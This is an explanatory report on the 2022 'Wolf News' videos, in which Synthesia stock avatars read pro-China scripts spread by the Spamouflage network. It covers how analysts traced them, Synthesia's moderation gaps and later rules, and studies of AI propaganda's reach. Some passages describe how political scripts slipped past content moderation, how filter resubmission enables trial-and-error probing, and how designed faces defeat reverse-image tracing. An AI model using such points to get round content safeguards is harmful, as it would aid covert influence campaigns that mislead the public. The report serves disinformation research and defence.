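# The "Wolf News" AI-generated news anchors in a pro-China influence campaign (2022–2023)

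## What were the Wolf News videos, and how were they traced?

Wolf News was an invented news outlet whose logo appeared on two videos. In late November 2022, a handful of accounts posted them on platforms including Facebook, Twitter (now X) and YouTube. In each video, a computer-generated presenter read a political script in English. The research firm Graphika published its findings on 7 February 2023 in a report titled *Deepfake It Till You Make It*. The report attributed the videos' distribution to Spamouflage, a network of fake accounts that promotes the interests of the Chinese Communist Party. It traced the presenters to Synthesia, a London company whose customers mostly make training and human-resources videos.

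An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Analysts call an operation state-aligned when it serves a state's interests but nobody has proved that the state runs it. Synthetic media is images, audio or video made or altered with AI. A deepfake is realistic synthetic media that shows a real person doing something they never did or, as with Wolf News, a person who does not exist.

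Synthesia's presenters are avatars modeled on footage of hired actors, and they speak scripts that customers type. The New York Times reported in *The People Onscreen Are Fake. The Disinformation Is Real* (2023) that customers could choose from more than 85 characters and 120 languages and accents, for as little as $30 a month. The tracing of Wolf News depended on the fact that these were stock avatars, open to every customer.

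### Spamouflage before Wolf News

Graphika gave Spamouflage its name in September 2019. Google calls the same network Dragonbridge, and Microsoft calls it Storm-1376. Nimmo, Eib and Tamora (2019), in *Cross-Platform Spam Network Targeted Hong Kong Protests*, started from 3.5 million tweets that Twitter had published after removing accounts it tied to the Chinese state. Several of those accounts repeatedly linked to one YouTube channel, Rumor Shredder. The analysts searched for its headlines and video addresses on YouTube, Twitter and Facebook, and found clusters of accounts posting the same clips, sometimes in the same order. The political material attacked Guo Wengui, a Chinese billionaire living in New York, and later the Hong Kong protesters. The accounts surrounded it with TikTok clips, cats and landscape photographs, apparently as camouflage, which gave the network its name.

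Much of the network consisted of accounts that had previously belonged to other people. A YouTube channel called Michael Welsh had more than 796,000 views, nearly all for episodes of the 1970s British sitcom *The Good Life*. Its uploads stopped in 2016 and resumed in June 2019 with a video urging Hong Kong to support the extradition law that had set off the protests. That video drew 45 views, and the ones after it drew about 30 each.

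In early 2020 the network turned to praising China's handling of Covid-19, and in June it began to post videos in English. *Spamouflage Goes to America*, by Nimmo, François and colleagues, describes these videos, which are recognisable forerunners of Wolf News. They were collages of news footage with an automated voice-over and headlines such as "Having fighted epidemic for half a century". The operators answered some official U.S. statements within 36 hours. Some of their accounts also had AI-generated faces as profile pictures, which Graphika had not seen this network use before. The videos had almost no audience. One channel's 38 videos from 2020 drew 472 views in total, though another account's copy of a video about the U.S. election recorded more than 14,000.

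By early 2021, a little of the Spamouflage network's output was reaching real users. Nimmo, Hubert and Cheng (2021), in *Spamouflage Breakout*, counted more than 1,400 different videos in just under a year. Venezuela's foreign minister and the former British MP George Galloway had amplified the network's posts, and Chinese diplomats had done so hundreds of times, perhaps without knowing that the accounts were fake. But only a handful of the network's many thousands of accounts had engaged real users.

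The network also fared poorly in 2022, the year of the Wolf News videos. Google's *Over 50,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity disrupted in 2022* ranked it as the most prolific influence operation the company tracked, and described most of its output as low-quality material with no political message. Nearly 60% of the 56,771 YouTube channels that Google took down had no subscribers, according to SoS-VO's *Google: Influence Operator Dragonbridge Floods Social Media*, a digest of Google's findings. The way the network posts is a large part of the reason. According to an analysis in Lawfare, Spamouflage posts much as sellers of knock-off trainers do, and X's anti-spam filters automatically hide some of its replies.

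### The two videos

Graphika found that the Wolf News videos largely resembled earlier Spamouflage videos. They ran between one and a half and three minutes and combined stock images and news footage with a robotic English voice-over. The logo was a grey-and-white silhouette of a wolf with the slogan "Focus on hot spots and broadcast in real time." Spamouflage had posed as a news outlet before, but it had not previously used anchors.

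In one video, about gun violence in the United States, a dark-haired, bearded man accuses the U.S. government of "hypocritical repetition of empty rhetoric". In the other, a woman talks about an international summit and the importance of cooperation between China and the United States to the world's economic recovery. As Graphika and the press described them, neither script relies on an invented event. Many Americans make the same complaint about gun violence, and the summit script is close to standard diplomatic language. The deception was about who was speaking and on whose behalf.

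The male anchor calls himself Alex on air, as AFP reported in VOA's *Research: Deepfake 'News Anchors' in Pro-China Footage*. The same avatar is listed as "Jason" in Synthesia's catalogue, and other customers had given him other names, including James, according to Radio Free Asia in *China's deepfake anchors spread disinformation on social media, Graphika says*. The female anchor's avatar is "Anna" in the catalogue.

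AFP called the pair stunningly real, while The New York Times described pixelated faces, hair that looked stuck to the head, stilted voices out of sync with the mouths, and captions full of grammatical mistakes. Both impressions are fair, because someone scrolling past a short clip watches it differently from a journalist who already knows it is fake.

Graphika found that five accounts posted the two videos at least five times between 22 and 30 November 2022, and that at least two more accounts re-shared the posts. No video passed 300 views. The New York Times contacted the platforms before publishing its story. Meta, which owns Facebook, deleted at least one account affiliated with the videos and declined to comment further, so it is unclear which rules it applied. Twitter did not reply. At least one account connected with the videos had evidently stayed up for about two months.

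### How Graphika traced the anchors

Graphika's analysts found the videos while following accounts they had already attributed to Spamouflage, and at first mistook the anchors for paid actors. The firm had seen a similar tactic in June 2021, when it analysed an unconnected operation in Pakistan that hired commercial script readers to narrate fake news reports.

To identify the actors, the analysts ran reverse image searches, which look for the same picture or face elsewhere on the web. They found the same man and woman in a wide range of marketing videos unrelated to China, speaking English, Arabic, Romanian and Spanish. The woman promoted a consulting company based in India. The man advertised freight-broker services and introduced himself by saying, "Hello, my name is Mr. Cruise. And I'm an avatar."

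The analysts traced the avatars to Synthesia. They established that customers had made all of these adverts with the company's products, then found both faces on its website, listed as avatars named "Anna" and "Jason".

Anyone with a still from the videos could have traced them this way, without special access. The method worked because the operators had picked presenters that dozens of ordinary businesses could pick too. Synthesia also let customers make avatars of themselves, or of other people who had given permission. A private avatar of that kind could not have been traced through freight adverts.

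Because the avatars were available to other customers, matching a face to the catalogue identified the tool but not its user. "Anna" also appeared, around the same time, in a video urging support for the government of Burkina Faso, and Graphika could not identify the people behind it. To identify the user, the analysts had to rely on the behaviour of the accounts.

### What Graphika called a first

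Graphika's analysts wrote in their report that the Wolf News videos were the first case they had observed of a state-aligned operation promoting video footage of AI-generated fictitious people. Much of the coverage presented this narrow claim as a broader one.

The claim covers only what one firm had seen, and the firm may have missed other cases. It is also limited to video, as influence operations, including Spamouflage, had used AI-generated still faces for years. It specifies fictitious people because faked footage of real people was already circulating. In 2022, a video falsely showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, announcing a surrender. The claim also covers only state-aligned operations, so an earlier political video by an unaffiliated group would not contradict it.

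Radio Free Asia dropped most of these limits and reported that AI-generated anchors had been used for political propaganda on social media for the first time. It also reported in the same article that China's state news agency, Xinhua, unveiled an AI newsreader in 2018 and said it would work on the agency's website and social media, which is a reason for caution about the claim. Xinhua used its own name, whereas viewers of Wolf News had no way to tell whose presenter they were watching.

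### Who made the footage, who spread it, and who runs the network

The evidence is strongest that Synthesia's software made the footage, weaker that Spamouflage spread it, and weakest that the Chinese state runs Spamouflage.

There is little doubt that the Wolf News videos were made with Synthesia's software. Graphika's analysts wrote that this was "almost certainly" the case because the anchors matched avatars in the company's catalogue. Victor Riparbelli, Synthesia's chief executive, then told The New York Times that the users who made the videos had broken its terms, which barred political content, and that it had suspended their accounts. His statement is credible because the company was in a position to know and had good reason to wish it were not true.

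Graphika judged that Spamouflage spread the videos, and its judgement was well informed. The firm had followed the network for more than three years, and the format, voice-overs and reliance on fake personas all matched the network's earlier output. But Graphika did not name the accounts in its report or explain why each belongs to the network, so outsiders cannot repeat this step as they can the image search. There is also no public evidence that the people who ran the fake accounts were the Synthesia customers who made the videos, and Riparbelli declined to share information about those customers. Graphika treats the two groups as the same people, which is the simplest reading because, as far as the firm found, only the network posted the two videos.

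Graphika's view of the state's role changed over time. In 2019 Nimmo and colleagues took Spamouflage's haste and clumsiness as signs that it was not state-backed. By August 2020 the firm had still found no connection to any government body, but in early 2021 it wrote that the network increasingly resembled a state-aligned one. It also described Wolf News as "state-aligned". Two disclosures later in 2023 made stronger claims about the state's role.

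In April 2023 the U.S. Department of Justice, in *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*, announced a case against 34 members of a task force called the 912 Special Project Working Group, all current or former officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police. Prosecutors allege that the officers worked from a ministry building in Beijing, where they ran thousands of fake personas, took their themes from headquarters and earned rewards for keeping accounts undetected. Investigators also reported finding official directions to write articles and make videos on set themes, including U.S. government policy. The case adds a named unit with a chain of command, but these remain allegations. All 34 defendants are at large and prosecutors believe they live in China, so a trial that would test the evidence looks unlikely.

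In August, Rosen (2023) announced in *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* that Meta could for the first time tie years of scattered activity to one operation and link it to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement". Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 Pages, and a few groups and Instagram accounts. Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Threat Report*, described clusters of accounts whose operators were hundreds of miles apart but shared the same internet proxies. Hundreds of accounts posted identical "personal" comments, occasionally with what looked like a serial number still attached. The operators posted on a workday schedule, with bursts in the mid-morning and early afternoon, Beijing time, breaks for lunch and supper, and a last burst in the evening.

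All of this is good evidence of central organisation, but a contractor's office would leave much the same evidence. The attribution depends on the link to the police, and Meta published no evidence for that link.

The connection between the American case and Spamouflage also depends largely on Meta's statements. O'Sullivan, Devine and Gordon noted in *China is using the world's largest known online disinformation operation* that the complaint never uses the name Spamouflage, but that a Meta spokesperson and private researchers regard the activity as the same. Ben Nimmo, who led Meta's threat intelligence, had confirmed the link on a press call in August, as reported by The Record in *Chinese law enforcement linked to largest covert influence operation ever discovered*. But Jack Stubbs, Graphika's vice president of intelligence, told The Record that his firm had found limited connections in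 open sources and held them with "low confidence".

Before he moved from Graphika to Meta, Nimmo co-wrote the 2019 report that doubted state backing. His change of mind is some evidence of that backing, because a platform can see technical traces that outside analysts cannot. But his work at both companies also makes their findings less independent than they look. Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington, denied the whole account and called the American accusation politically motivated.

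The Justice Department's announcement does not mention the Wolf News videos, and Meta's chapter on Spamouflage does not mention AI-generated presenters. In Michigan Public's *Meta says Chinese, Russian influence operations are among the biggest* (2023), the NPR correspondent Shannon Bond listed AI-generated anchors among the network's past work, but as her own background rather than a finding by Meta. According to O'Sullivan and colleagues, prosecutors also alleged that the officers were assigned in 2022 to use the anniversary of George Floyd's murder to expose police brutality in the United States. A script about American gun violence would fit such orders, but that is weak evidence of a connection. The claim that Chinese police commissioned the two videos depends on Graphika's attribution of the accounts, Meta's merging of the clusters, and a link to the police that Meta has not documented.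 The weaker claim that the videos are state-aligned requires only Graphika's attribution.

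## Why did Synthesia's rules not stop the videos, and what did it change?

When the Wolf News videos appeared, Synthesia already prohibited political content and claimed to check every video before releasing it, but it did not reliably enforce the ban. Victor Riparbelli, the chief executive, said the videos got through because scripts like these are hard to recognise as disinformation. They are, but moderators could have applied the ban on political content without recognising the scripts as disinformation.

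### How the service worked

Each stock avatar began with footage of a hired actor. AFP's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms -- and regretted it* (2025) describes a typical session in this industry, in which the actor spends half a day with a green screen and a teleprompter, displaying a range of emotions. The software can then make the actor's likeness deliver any script, in languages the actor may not speak.

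In early 2023, a Synthesia customer could type a script and get a finished video in minutes. The company advertised the process as "as easy as writing an email". Its catalogue of avatars included a grey-haired executive called George, Carlo in a hard hat and Samuel in a white lab coat, according to The New York Times. Customers made about 10,000 videos a month, according to *Deep fake news videos ramp up misinformation in Venezuela* (2023), a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times. Its customers included the advertising group WPP and Britain's National Health Service, which used the avatars to give health information in several languages.

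Stiff delivery does little harm in a staff training course. A propagandist used the same catalogue to get a presenter who looked right for American television, cost almost nothing and could not refuse to read the script.

### What Synthesia had promised

In 2022 Synthesia described its safeguards to Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, which was collecting evidence on online safety. The company wrote that it screened all content internally before customers received it, using software to handle the volume and human moderators to judge context. Synthesia also distanced itself from the Silicon Valley idea of a "public town square" where users can say anything.

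Synthesia restricted its stock avatars more tightly than the avatars customers made of themselves. It barred everyone from using stock avatars in content about politics, religion, race, gender or sexuality. Synthesia said this was to protect the actors, who might not want their faces attached to other people's opinions.

The weak point in Synthesia's rules was that the company had not yet built identity checks into the way it signed customers up. It told Ofcom that it intended to add "Know Your Customer" checks, with which a business verifies who its clients are, as it continued to grow. Its ethics guidelines, as The Irish Times quoted them, promised to release the product only to "trusted clients", but it is hard to see how Synthesia could have known which clients to trust without such checks.

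### Why the scripts got through

Riparbelli told The New York Times that he took "full responsibility for anything that happens on our platform", and he called on policymakers to set clearer rules for the use of such tools. He said Synthesia had four people working to prevent illicit content. They could readily identify hate speech, slurs, and explicit words or images, but misinformation without these was much harder to spot. After watching one of the Wolf News videos, he said it was "very difficult to ascertain that this is misinformation".

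Software can match a slur against a list, but a sentence praising cooperation between China and the United States contains no word that marks it as propaganda, and a chamber of commerce might have written it. A moderator reading a script cannot tell who is secretly sponsoring it or which accounts will later post the video. The operators may also have added the logo and news footage afterwards with other software, in which case Synthesia's staff would have seen only a man in a studio complaining about gun violence.

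The four moderators also had little time. If they had viewed all 10,000 videos a month themselves, each would have had about 120 to review every working day, or roughly four minutes per video. Software did some of the reviewing, so this is only a rough estimate, but at that pace they would have had no time to look into who a customer was.

None of this explains why the ban on political content failed. The ban covered true statements as well as false ones, and a script attacking the U.S. government over gun violence is clearly political. In 2025, Alexandru Voica, Synthesia's head of corporate affairs, told AFP that a few videos had got past moderation partly because of "a gap in our enforcement for factually accurate but polarizing type content", and for exaggerated claims and propaganda. AFP had asked about the videos from Burkina Faso, but his description fits the Wolf News videos equally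 well.

### Mali, Burkina Faso and Venezuela

Synthesia's technology had been misused before. In February 2022, Africanews described a fake news broadcast circulating in Mali that claimed France was bribing political parties to oppose the country's military rulers. France 24 journalist Catherine Bennett debunked what appears to be the same video. She ran a reverse image search, as Graphika's analysts later did for Wolf News, and found the presenter speaking other languages in unrelated clips.

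Bennett told the story in a BBC Radio 4 series that Henry Ajder, a specialist in synthetic media, presented in spring 2022. According to a summary by Metaphysic, the AI company where Ajder worked, Riparbelli told him that Synthesia had banned the user 24 hours later and updated its system "to be even more aware of news content", and that "right now everything goes through moderation". Later that year, a customer used the same service to make two news bulletins about American politics and Chinese diplomacy.

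In January 2023, before Graphika published its findings, two more videos began to circulate on WhatsApp. Their presenters introduced themselves as pan-Africanists and urged support for Burkina Faso's new military government, which had taken power in a coup the previous September. VICE's *Someone Made AI Videos of ‘Americans’ Backing a Military Coup* (2023) confirmed that Synthesia's software had produced them. Synthesia banned the user and again declined to say who it was. Some people on Twitter blamed Wagner, the Russian mercenary group, but DW reported that nobody could prove a connection. Riparbelli said, as he later would about Wolf News, that the scripts contained no explicit language and took "deep contextual understanding of the subject matter" to judge.

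VICE also noticed one of the Burkina Faso avatars in a tutorial on Synthesia's YouTube account. Its script included the claim that, thanks to a team of content moderators, "it is impossible to spread misinformation, disinformation or obscenity" with the product. Riparbelli was much closer to the truth when he told VICE that "no system will ever be perfect."

Avatars with American accents next appeared on a YouTube channel called House of News, where they reported that tales of Venezuela's poverty were exaggerated and that millions of Venezuelans were flocking to the beaches for carnival. Venezuelan state television showed the clips as if they came from genuine U.S. news channels, according to Semafor's *AI avatars are spreading pro-Venezuela propaganda* (2023), which drew on the Spanish newspaper El País. At least one of the videos dates from February 2023, so Synthesia was still producing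 political news bulletins for an unvetted customer weeks after the Burkina Faso case. This time one of Synthesia's own employees found the video, but on Twitter, after the customer had published it.

In all four cases, somebody noticed the video only after it was circulating. That is a poor record for a company whose selling point was moderating videos when they were created. These cases do not show how often the screening worked, because a propaganda video that Synthesia refused to make would never have become a news story.

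Banning the customer achieved little because the videos were already out and a new account cost $30. Caracas Chronicles' *Machine Learning From the Revolution* (2023) recounts that Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro introduced an AI presenter called Sira on his television show a few weeks after the House of News ban.

### New rules for news and politics

According to The Irish Times, Synthesia had announced several changes by mid-March 2023. It banned all content in the style of a news report, promised a digital watermark identifying videos as AI-generated, and tightened its review of each video. It also let moderators see whether the company had rejected a customer's earlier requests. Until then, a customer whose script had been refused could apparently try again with a moderator who didn't know about the first attempt.

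The ban on news soon had an exception, and may have had one from the start. Synthesia's *Launching a new framework for Responsible Practices for Synthetic media* (2024) is dated June 2024, but the text seems to come from the launch of industry guidelines by the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. *The Partnership on AI publishes Synthesia's case study* (Voica, 2024) puts that launch in early 2023. According to the launch text, customers could make news-like videos once Synthesia had verified their credentials. Customers expressing political or religious opinions had to use a custom avatar, so that their own face appeared in the video. The text mentions watermarks only for "certain cases, such as our free demos", which is much less than the Financial Times report had suggested.

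Over the next year the company limited the exception to its most expensive plan. Voica told GZERO Media (2024) in July that only news organisations with an enterprise subscription, the plan for large organisations, could make news content. In August, Synthesia's *Navigating the complexities of content moderation* (2024) said that Graphika's findings and the New York Times story had led the company to ban political content with stock avatars and news-like content from accounts outside the enterprise plan. Only the news rule can have been new, since Synthesia had told Ofcom in 2022 about the ban on political content. The company presumably began to enforce that ban.

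Synthesia also said in August 2024 that it had dedicated 10% of its headcount to trust and safety. That is clearly more than four people, but the two figures are not quite comparable. The company had spread safety work across its product and engineering teams, so the 10% may include people who never look at a customer's video.

The new rules avoid the difficulty that Riparbelli described. A moderator no longer needs to know whether Venezuela's economy is recovering, only whether the script is news or politics, which avatar the customer has chosen, and which plan the customer pays for. As a result, Synthesia also turns away a good deal of accurate and harmless material.

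### How well the new system works

Synthesia paid an outside firm, Risky Business Solutions, to test its moderation in 2024, and published the results itself. Two investigators spent a month trying to make harmful videos. The system blocked every attempt at polarising, news-like political content. A moderator mistakenly approved one altered video with misinformation about COVID-19 after the software had flagged it. Synthesia also refused a factually accurate current-affairs video and cited its misinformation policy, an explanation the testers thought would confuse an honest customer.

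The company deserves some credit for publishing a failure. But it did not include in its post how many videos the testers attempted, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate. A network that posts in bulk, as Spamouflage does, needs only an occasional success.

*Introducing Futuresafe, our new responsible creation report* (Voica, 2025) and *Why we're partnering with Cinder* (Voica, 2026) summarise more figures from the company's annual reports.

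| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked by software | 6.56 million | 11.58 million |
| Items removed by software | 314,403 | 841,957 |
| Items sent to human reviewers | 792,586 | 441,086 |
| Items removed by human reviewers | 138,692 | 70,272 |
| Appeals from customers | over 5,500 | 12,450 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 21.5% | about 31% |

Synthesia's software removed about 5% of what it checked in 2024 and about 7% in 2025, while the number of items reviewed by a person fell by almost half. Customers who appealed also won more often. Synthesia sees these changes as healthy automation that lets people concentrate on the hard cases, but they could equally mean that the software was making more mistakes. The company cannot count how many propaganda videos the system let through, which is the most important figure for a case like Wolf News.

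A test by the Belgian public broadcaster RTBF in spring 2026 is more independent evidence, though this account of it comes from Voica. RTBF's journalists tried to make scams, political propaganda and racist content with several AI video tools. Voica writes that Synthesia blocked their attempts and that several competitors' tools produced everything they asked for. If so, the operators of a campaign like Wolf News would now find Synthesia a poor choice, but they could easily find another supplier.

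### The actors

The people whose faces appeared in these videos had agreed to become avatars but had no say over individual scripts. Synthesia licenses an actor's likeness for three years for a flat fee (Voica, 2025, *Synthesia launches talent experience program*). Connor Yeates, a British actor and model, received the equivalent of 4,600 euros. He told The Guardian in 2024 that he had been sleeping on a friend's sofa and needed the money. His avatar was later used to promote Ibrahim Traoré, Burkina Faso's military ruler.

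Mark Torres, a creative director in London, learned that his avatar had been used in such propaganda when The Guardian showed him a clip. Futurism used his response as its headline: *"People will think I am involved in the coup."* He had not heard of the country where it took place.

Dan Dewhirst, a British actor whose avatar read the news for House of News, is the most awkward case for Synthesia. He had worried about misuse well before the videos appeared. Far Out's *How did British actor Dan Dewhirst become the face* reports that he contacted his agent, union and lawyers with concerns about the scope of his contract, and that Synthesia assured him nobody would use his avatar for anything illegal or unsavoury. He told The Guardian that the videos had damaged his mental health and may have lost him clients. In a statement through the actors' union Equity, quoted in International Business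 Times' *Actor Sells Likeness To AI Firm*, he called for "cast iron safeguards".

A Synthesia spokesperson told The Guardian that the company explains its terms and technology to actors at the start so that they know what the platform can do. That would answer an actor who was surprised by what the platform could do, but not Dewhirst, who had raised his worries and received the company's assurance that nothing of the kind would happen. Synthesia had told Ofcom that it kept stock avatars out of politics for the actors' sake, so its lax enforcement let down the actors first.

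Voica's 2025 post says that actors can opt out at any time, after which Synthesia deletes their avatar and customers cannot make new videos with it. Existing videos remain in circulation. The post also announced a $1 million pool of company shares for selected actors, but Synthesia chooses them for their popularity with customers or their part in its marketing, and misuse of an actor's face is not a criterion.

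### The rules in 2026

Synthesia's current *Acceptable Use Policy* bars customers from using a stock avatar in a news broadcast or political campaign, or to comment on current events or politics, without the company's written consent. It also forbids propaganda and disinformation campaigns with any avatar. According to a help page by Diaz-Gomes in *Disagreeable Content*, customers need both an enterprise plan and a custom avatar to report on current events or express political opinions. They may not use stock avatars even for made-up stories in the form of a news report. Both Wolf News scripts would break these rules in several ways.

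In other areas, the company has been loosening its controls. In April, Synthesia (2026) announced that it was working to reduce wrongful rejections by its filters, which it had initially set to be strict. Customers can now edit and resubmit a rejected video, whereas previously they could lose the whole project. This is fairer to customers who make honest mistakes, but it also makes it easier to find out by trial and error what the filters will accept. In 2024, Synthesia had presented the difficulty of doing this as a deterrent.

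The same announcement widened the meaning of "custom avatar". Customers can now design an artificial face as well as submit their own, and both kinds of custom avatar have more relaxed rules than stock avatars. The original argument for letting custom avatars talk about politics was that speakers would be showing their own faces, and a designed face removes that safeguard. It is unclear from Synthesia's published rules whether a designed face may deliver political content, because the policy requires consent from "the individual" and a designed face does not belong to a real person who could consent.

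If the company does allow it, a reverse image search like Graphika's would find nothing, and only Synthesia could connect the face to a customer. In June, Synthesia (2026) wrote that it was still building the system that would let it "reliably know who is making a piece of content". It had told Ofcom four years earlier that it intended to check its customers' identities.

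## How many people saw the videos, and have AI presenters gained influence since?

Very few people watched the Wolf News videos. Graphika identified no video with more than 300 views, but it is unclear whether it counted views per video or per posting. The two videos had at most 600 views in total if it counted per video, or 1,500 if it counted each of the five postings it found separately. Some of those views probably came from the network's own accounts and from the analysts tracking it.

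A month of Synthesia cost $30, so an operator spent at least two cents per view on the higher estimate of views and at least five cents on the lower, excluding wages. The software made the videos cheap to produce, but the network still lacked an audience and distributed them through the same kind of fake accounts as before.

The view counts are incomplete because Graphika could count views only for the copies it found, and copies forwarded in private chats have no public view counter. Press coverage later showed the anchors to a far larger audience but presented them as fakes, so few of those viewers are likely to have mistaken Alex for a real newsreader.

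We also can't learn much from the low view counts about whether avatars persuade people, because hardly anyone opened the videos. Finding out would take an experiment in which participants have to watch.

### Do artificial presenters and AI-written propaganda persuade?

Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues ran such an experiment in September 2023, with tools from roughly the same period as Wolf News (*Is Seeing Believing?*, 2026). They filmed an actor giving a seven-minute lesson about viruses, then made versions with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice, or both. Each of 365 Americans watched one version and rated its credibility from 1 to 7. The real recording averaged 6.18 and the fully synthetic version 5.64. Changing only the face or only the voice made no statistically significant difference. Viewers learned equally well from all four versions.

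Of the viewers who saw the fully synthetic version, 54% said it had been digitally altered, compared with 14% of those who saw the real one. In a separate experiment with 355 people, the researchers delayed the sound by a second, a cruder version of the fault that The New York Times noticed in the Wolf News anchors. Viewers found the presenter less vivid than in the unaltered video, but did not rate the lesson as significantly less credible.

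A poor artificial presenter seems to make a message slightly less believable, but not to stop people from believing it. But the lesson was politically neutral, and the researchers measured whether people believed it, not whether it changed their opinions. Viewers may be more suspicious of a stranger attacking their government.

There is better evidence on how written propaganda affects opinions. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six articles from covert campaigns that probably served Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write new articles on the same topics. They surveyed 8,221 Americans in December 2021. Among people who had read no article on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the propagandists' main point, compared with 43.5% of those who read a GPT-3 article and 47.4% of those who read the original. When a fluent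 English speaker improved the instructions and the researchers used the best of three outputs, agreement among people who read the GPT-3 articles rose to 52.7%.

These are large effects, but the researchers measured them immediately after people read an article in the survey. They show what propaganda can do to someone who reads it, and Wolf News had hardly any viewers. Language models have improved greatly since 2021. They now do better than expert human persuaders in written conversation, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), though a recorded anchor cannot answer a viewer's objections as a chatbot can.

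The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* explains why reach usually determines how many people a message persuades. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one. If we generously assume that all 1,500 possible views of Wolf News came from different people, and that the videos were as persuasive as the GPT-3 articles, about 290 people would have come to agree with the script. A video with 12 million viewers would match that by persuading one in 40,000.

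### Were Graphika's predictions right?

In their 2023 report, Graphika's analysts predicted that influence operations would keep using whichever commercial tools were easiest to get, and would produce more deceptive content, faster. They also expected the content to improve in quality and become harder to detect and verify. They did not predict larger audiences, and warned that AI was "not a magic cure-all".

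The prediction about tools came true within a year. Before Taiwan's January 2024 elections, Spamouflage was using anchors made with CapCut, a video editor from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owned TikTok. Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* describes these anchors in campaigns about Taiwanese officials and about Myanmar. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that one anchor made unsupported claims that the presidential candidate William Lai had fathered illegitimate children. Those claims were much closer to ordinary disinformation than anything in the Wolf News scripts, and Synthesia's moderators could not stop them because the operators had switched to another company's tool.

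Microsoft's *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* (2024) dates the network's use of AI anchors to "at least February 2023", the month Graphika published its report. The Wolf News videos are a few months older. Microsoft also found that the network's output of anchor videos grew in the months before April 2024. It wrote that the wider surge in AI content "fails to sway", a judgement that seems to be based on online engagement rather than a survey of voters. Lai's election win is consistent with that judgement but does not prove it.

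The clearest measurement of increased output comes from a text operation. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles from other sites almost word for word. They then began using GPT-3 to rewrite the articles, and published 2.4 times as many a day as in their busier period before the change, though other changes at the site may have contributed to the increase. In a survey experiment with 880 Americans, the rewritten articles about the war in Ukraine were about as persuasive as the copied ones.

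Graphika returned to its own predictions in November 2025. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, reviewed nine operations, most of them linked to China or Russia:

| Operation | Some of its uses of AI |
|---|---|
| Doppelgänger | Content for imitations of real news sites |
| CopyCop | Rewriting and translating news for invented local outlets |
| Spamouflage | Profile pictures, personas and video presenters |
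| Falsos Amigos | Summaries and translations of Chinese state television's articles |
| Shadow Play | Voice-overs and thumbnails for YouTube videos |
| Sneer Review | Short posts and the comments beneath them |
| Operation Overload | Voice-overs and altered videos of European officials |
| Operation Undercut | Cartoons and altered videos about European politics |
| Pro-India celebrity videos | Imitations of famous voices, including Oprah Winfrey's |

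Sadek and Fulde-Hardy concluded that AI had made such operations faster and larger, but that their material was still poor and reached few real people. Some of CopyCop's articles still contained instructions to the AI. The lips and bodies of Spamouflage's presenters still moved out of sync, and their scripts were full of grammatical errors, much the same faults that journalists had noticed in Wolf News. But the network had become slightly more ambitious. Before the 2024 U.S. elections, it used one avatar both as the face of an X account called Harlan_RNC and as the narrator of political videos, which gave the presenter an identity outside the videos.

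The nine cases are a weak basis for a general claim about AI propaganda. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy called them representative of documented operations, but operations are documented only after someone detects them, and clumsy ones are easier to detect. The sample could therefore be missing campaigns with convincing presenters and well-disguised accounts. Still, Graphika sells its services to organisations worried about these threats, so it had little commercial reason to say that expectations had been "largely overstated".

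*More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a 2026 analysis by Two Six Technologies, points the other way. The company used machine learning to find covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X, between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country in each year from 2024 to 2026. It found that these accounts had halved their number of posts and behaved less like bots. The share of original posts with images doubled among pro-Chinese accounts and more than quadrupled among pro-Russian ones. Two Six Technologies sells this kind of analysis, so it stands to gain if clients believe covert campaigns are becoming more sophisticated. More images and slower posting are also indirect signs of quality, and the company considered AI only a probable cause of the change.

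Both companies found little engagement. Two Six Technologies found that a typical account received one like, share or other response for every 3 to 50 posts. The exceptions were about 15 pro-Russian accounts a year with tens of thousands of followers, which averaged only 17 to 22 responses per post.

Spamouflage's activity in 2026 shows wider use of AI more than better presenters. Graphika's *Deepfakes, Noise and Doubt* describes the network's campaign around the February election for the Tibetan government in exile. Spamouflage accounts on Tumblr published AI-generated articles in English and Tibetan at the same time, while 103 coordinated accounts on X posted AI-generated cartoons of the candidates. YouTube videos accused the election commission of ignoring complaints. Such an operation would once have struggled to produce fluent Tibetan, which may be more useful for reaching a small electorate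 than an American-looking anchor.

The prediction about detection has come true in one respect. *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, July 2026) described more than 300 accounts and channels that used either recurring AI-generated "experts" or deepfakes of real commentators. Sadek and Turner could not work out where the invented faces came from. A reverse image search, which identified Anna and Jason, helps only if the same face also appears somewhere that indicates its source. One of the new faces appeared on 154 channels, but this did not reveal who had made it.

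But most of the YouTube videos carried a label saying that they contained altered or synthetic material, so the presenters were no harder to recognise as artificial, even though they had become harder to trace. Viewers subscribed anyway, and some left comments and questions for the presenters. Much of the commentary in the videos was factual, though pro-China and anti-Western themes recurred. Sadek and Turner could not confirm that the accounts belonged to a single network, and thought that some might be run for money.

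### AI presenters that reached millions

Other artificial presenters have drawn audiences thousands of times larger than that of Wolf News. In March 2026 the Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, described 26 YouTube channels in English and Russian that mixed real news with invented events. One video falsely reported that a Russian attack had destroyed the Ukrainian port of Mykolaiv. The channels had almost two million subscribers and more than 1.8 billion views, according to the lab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*.

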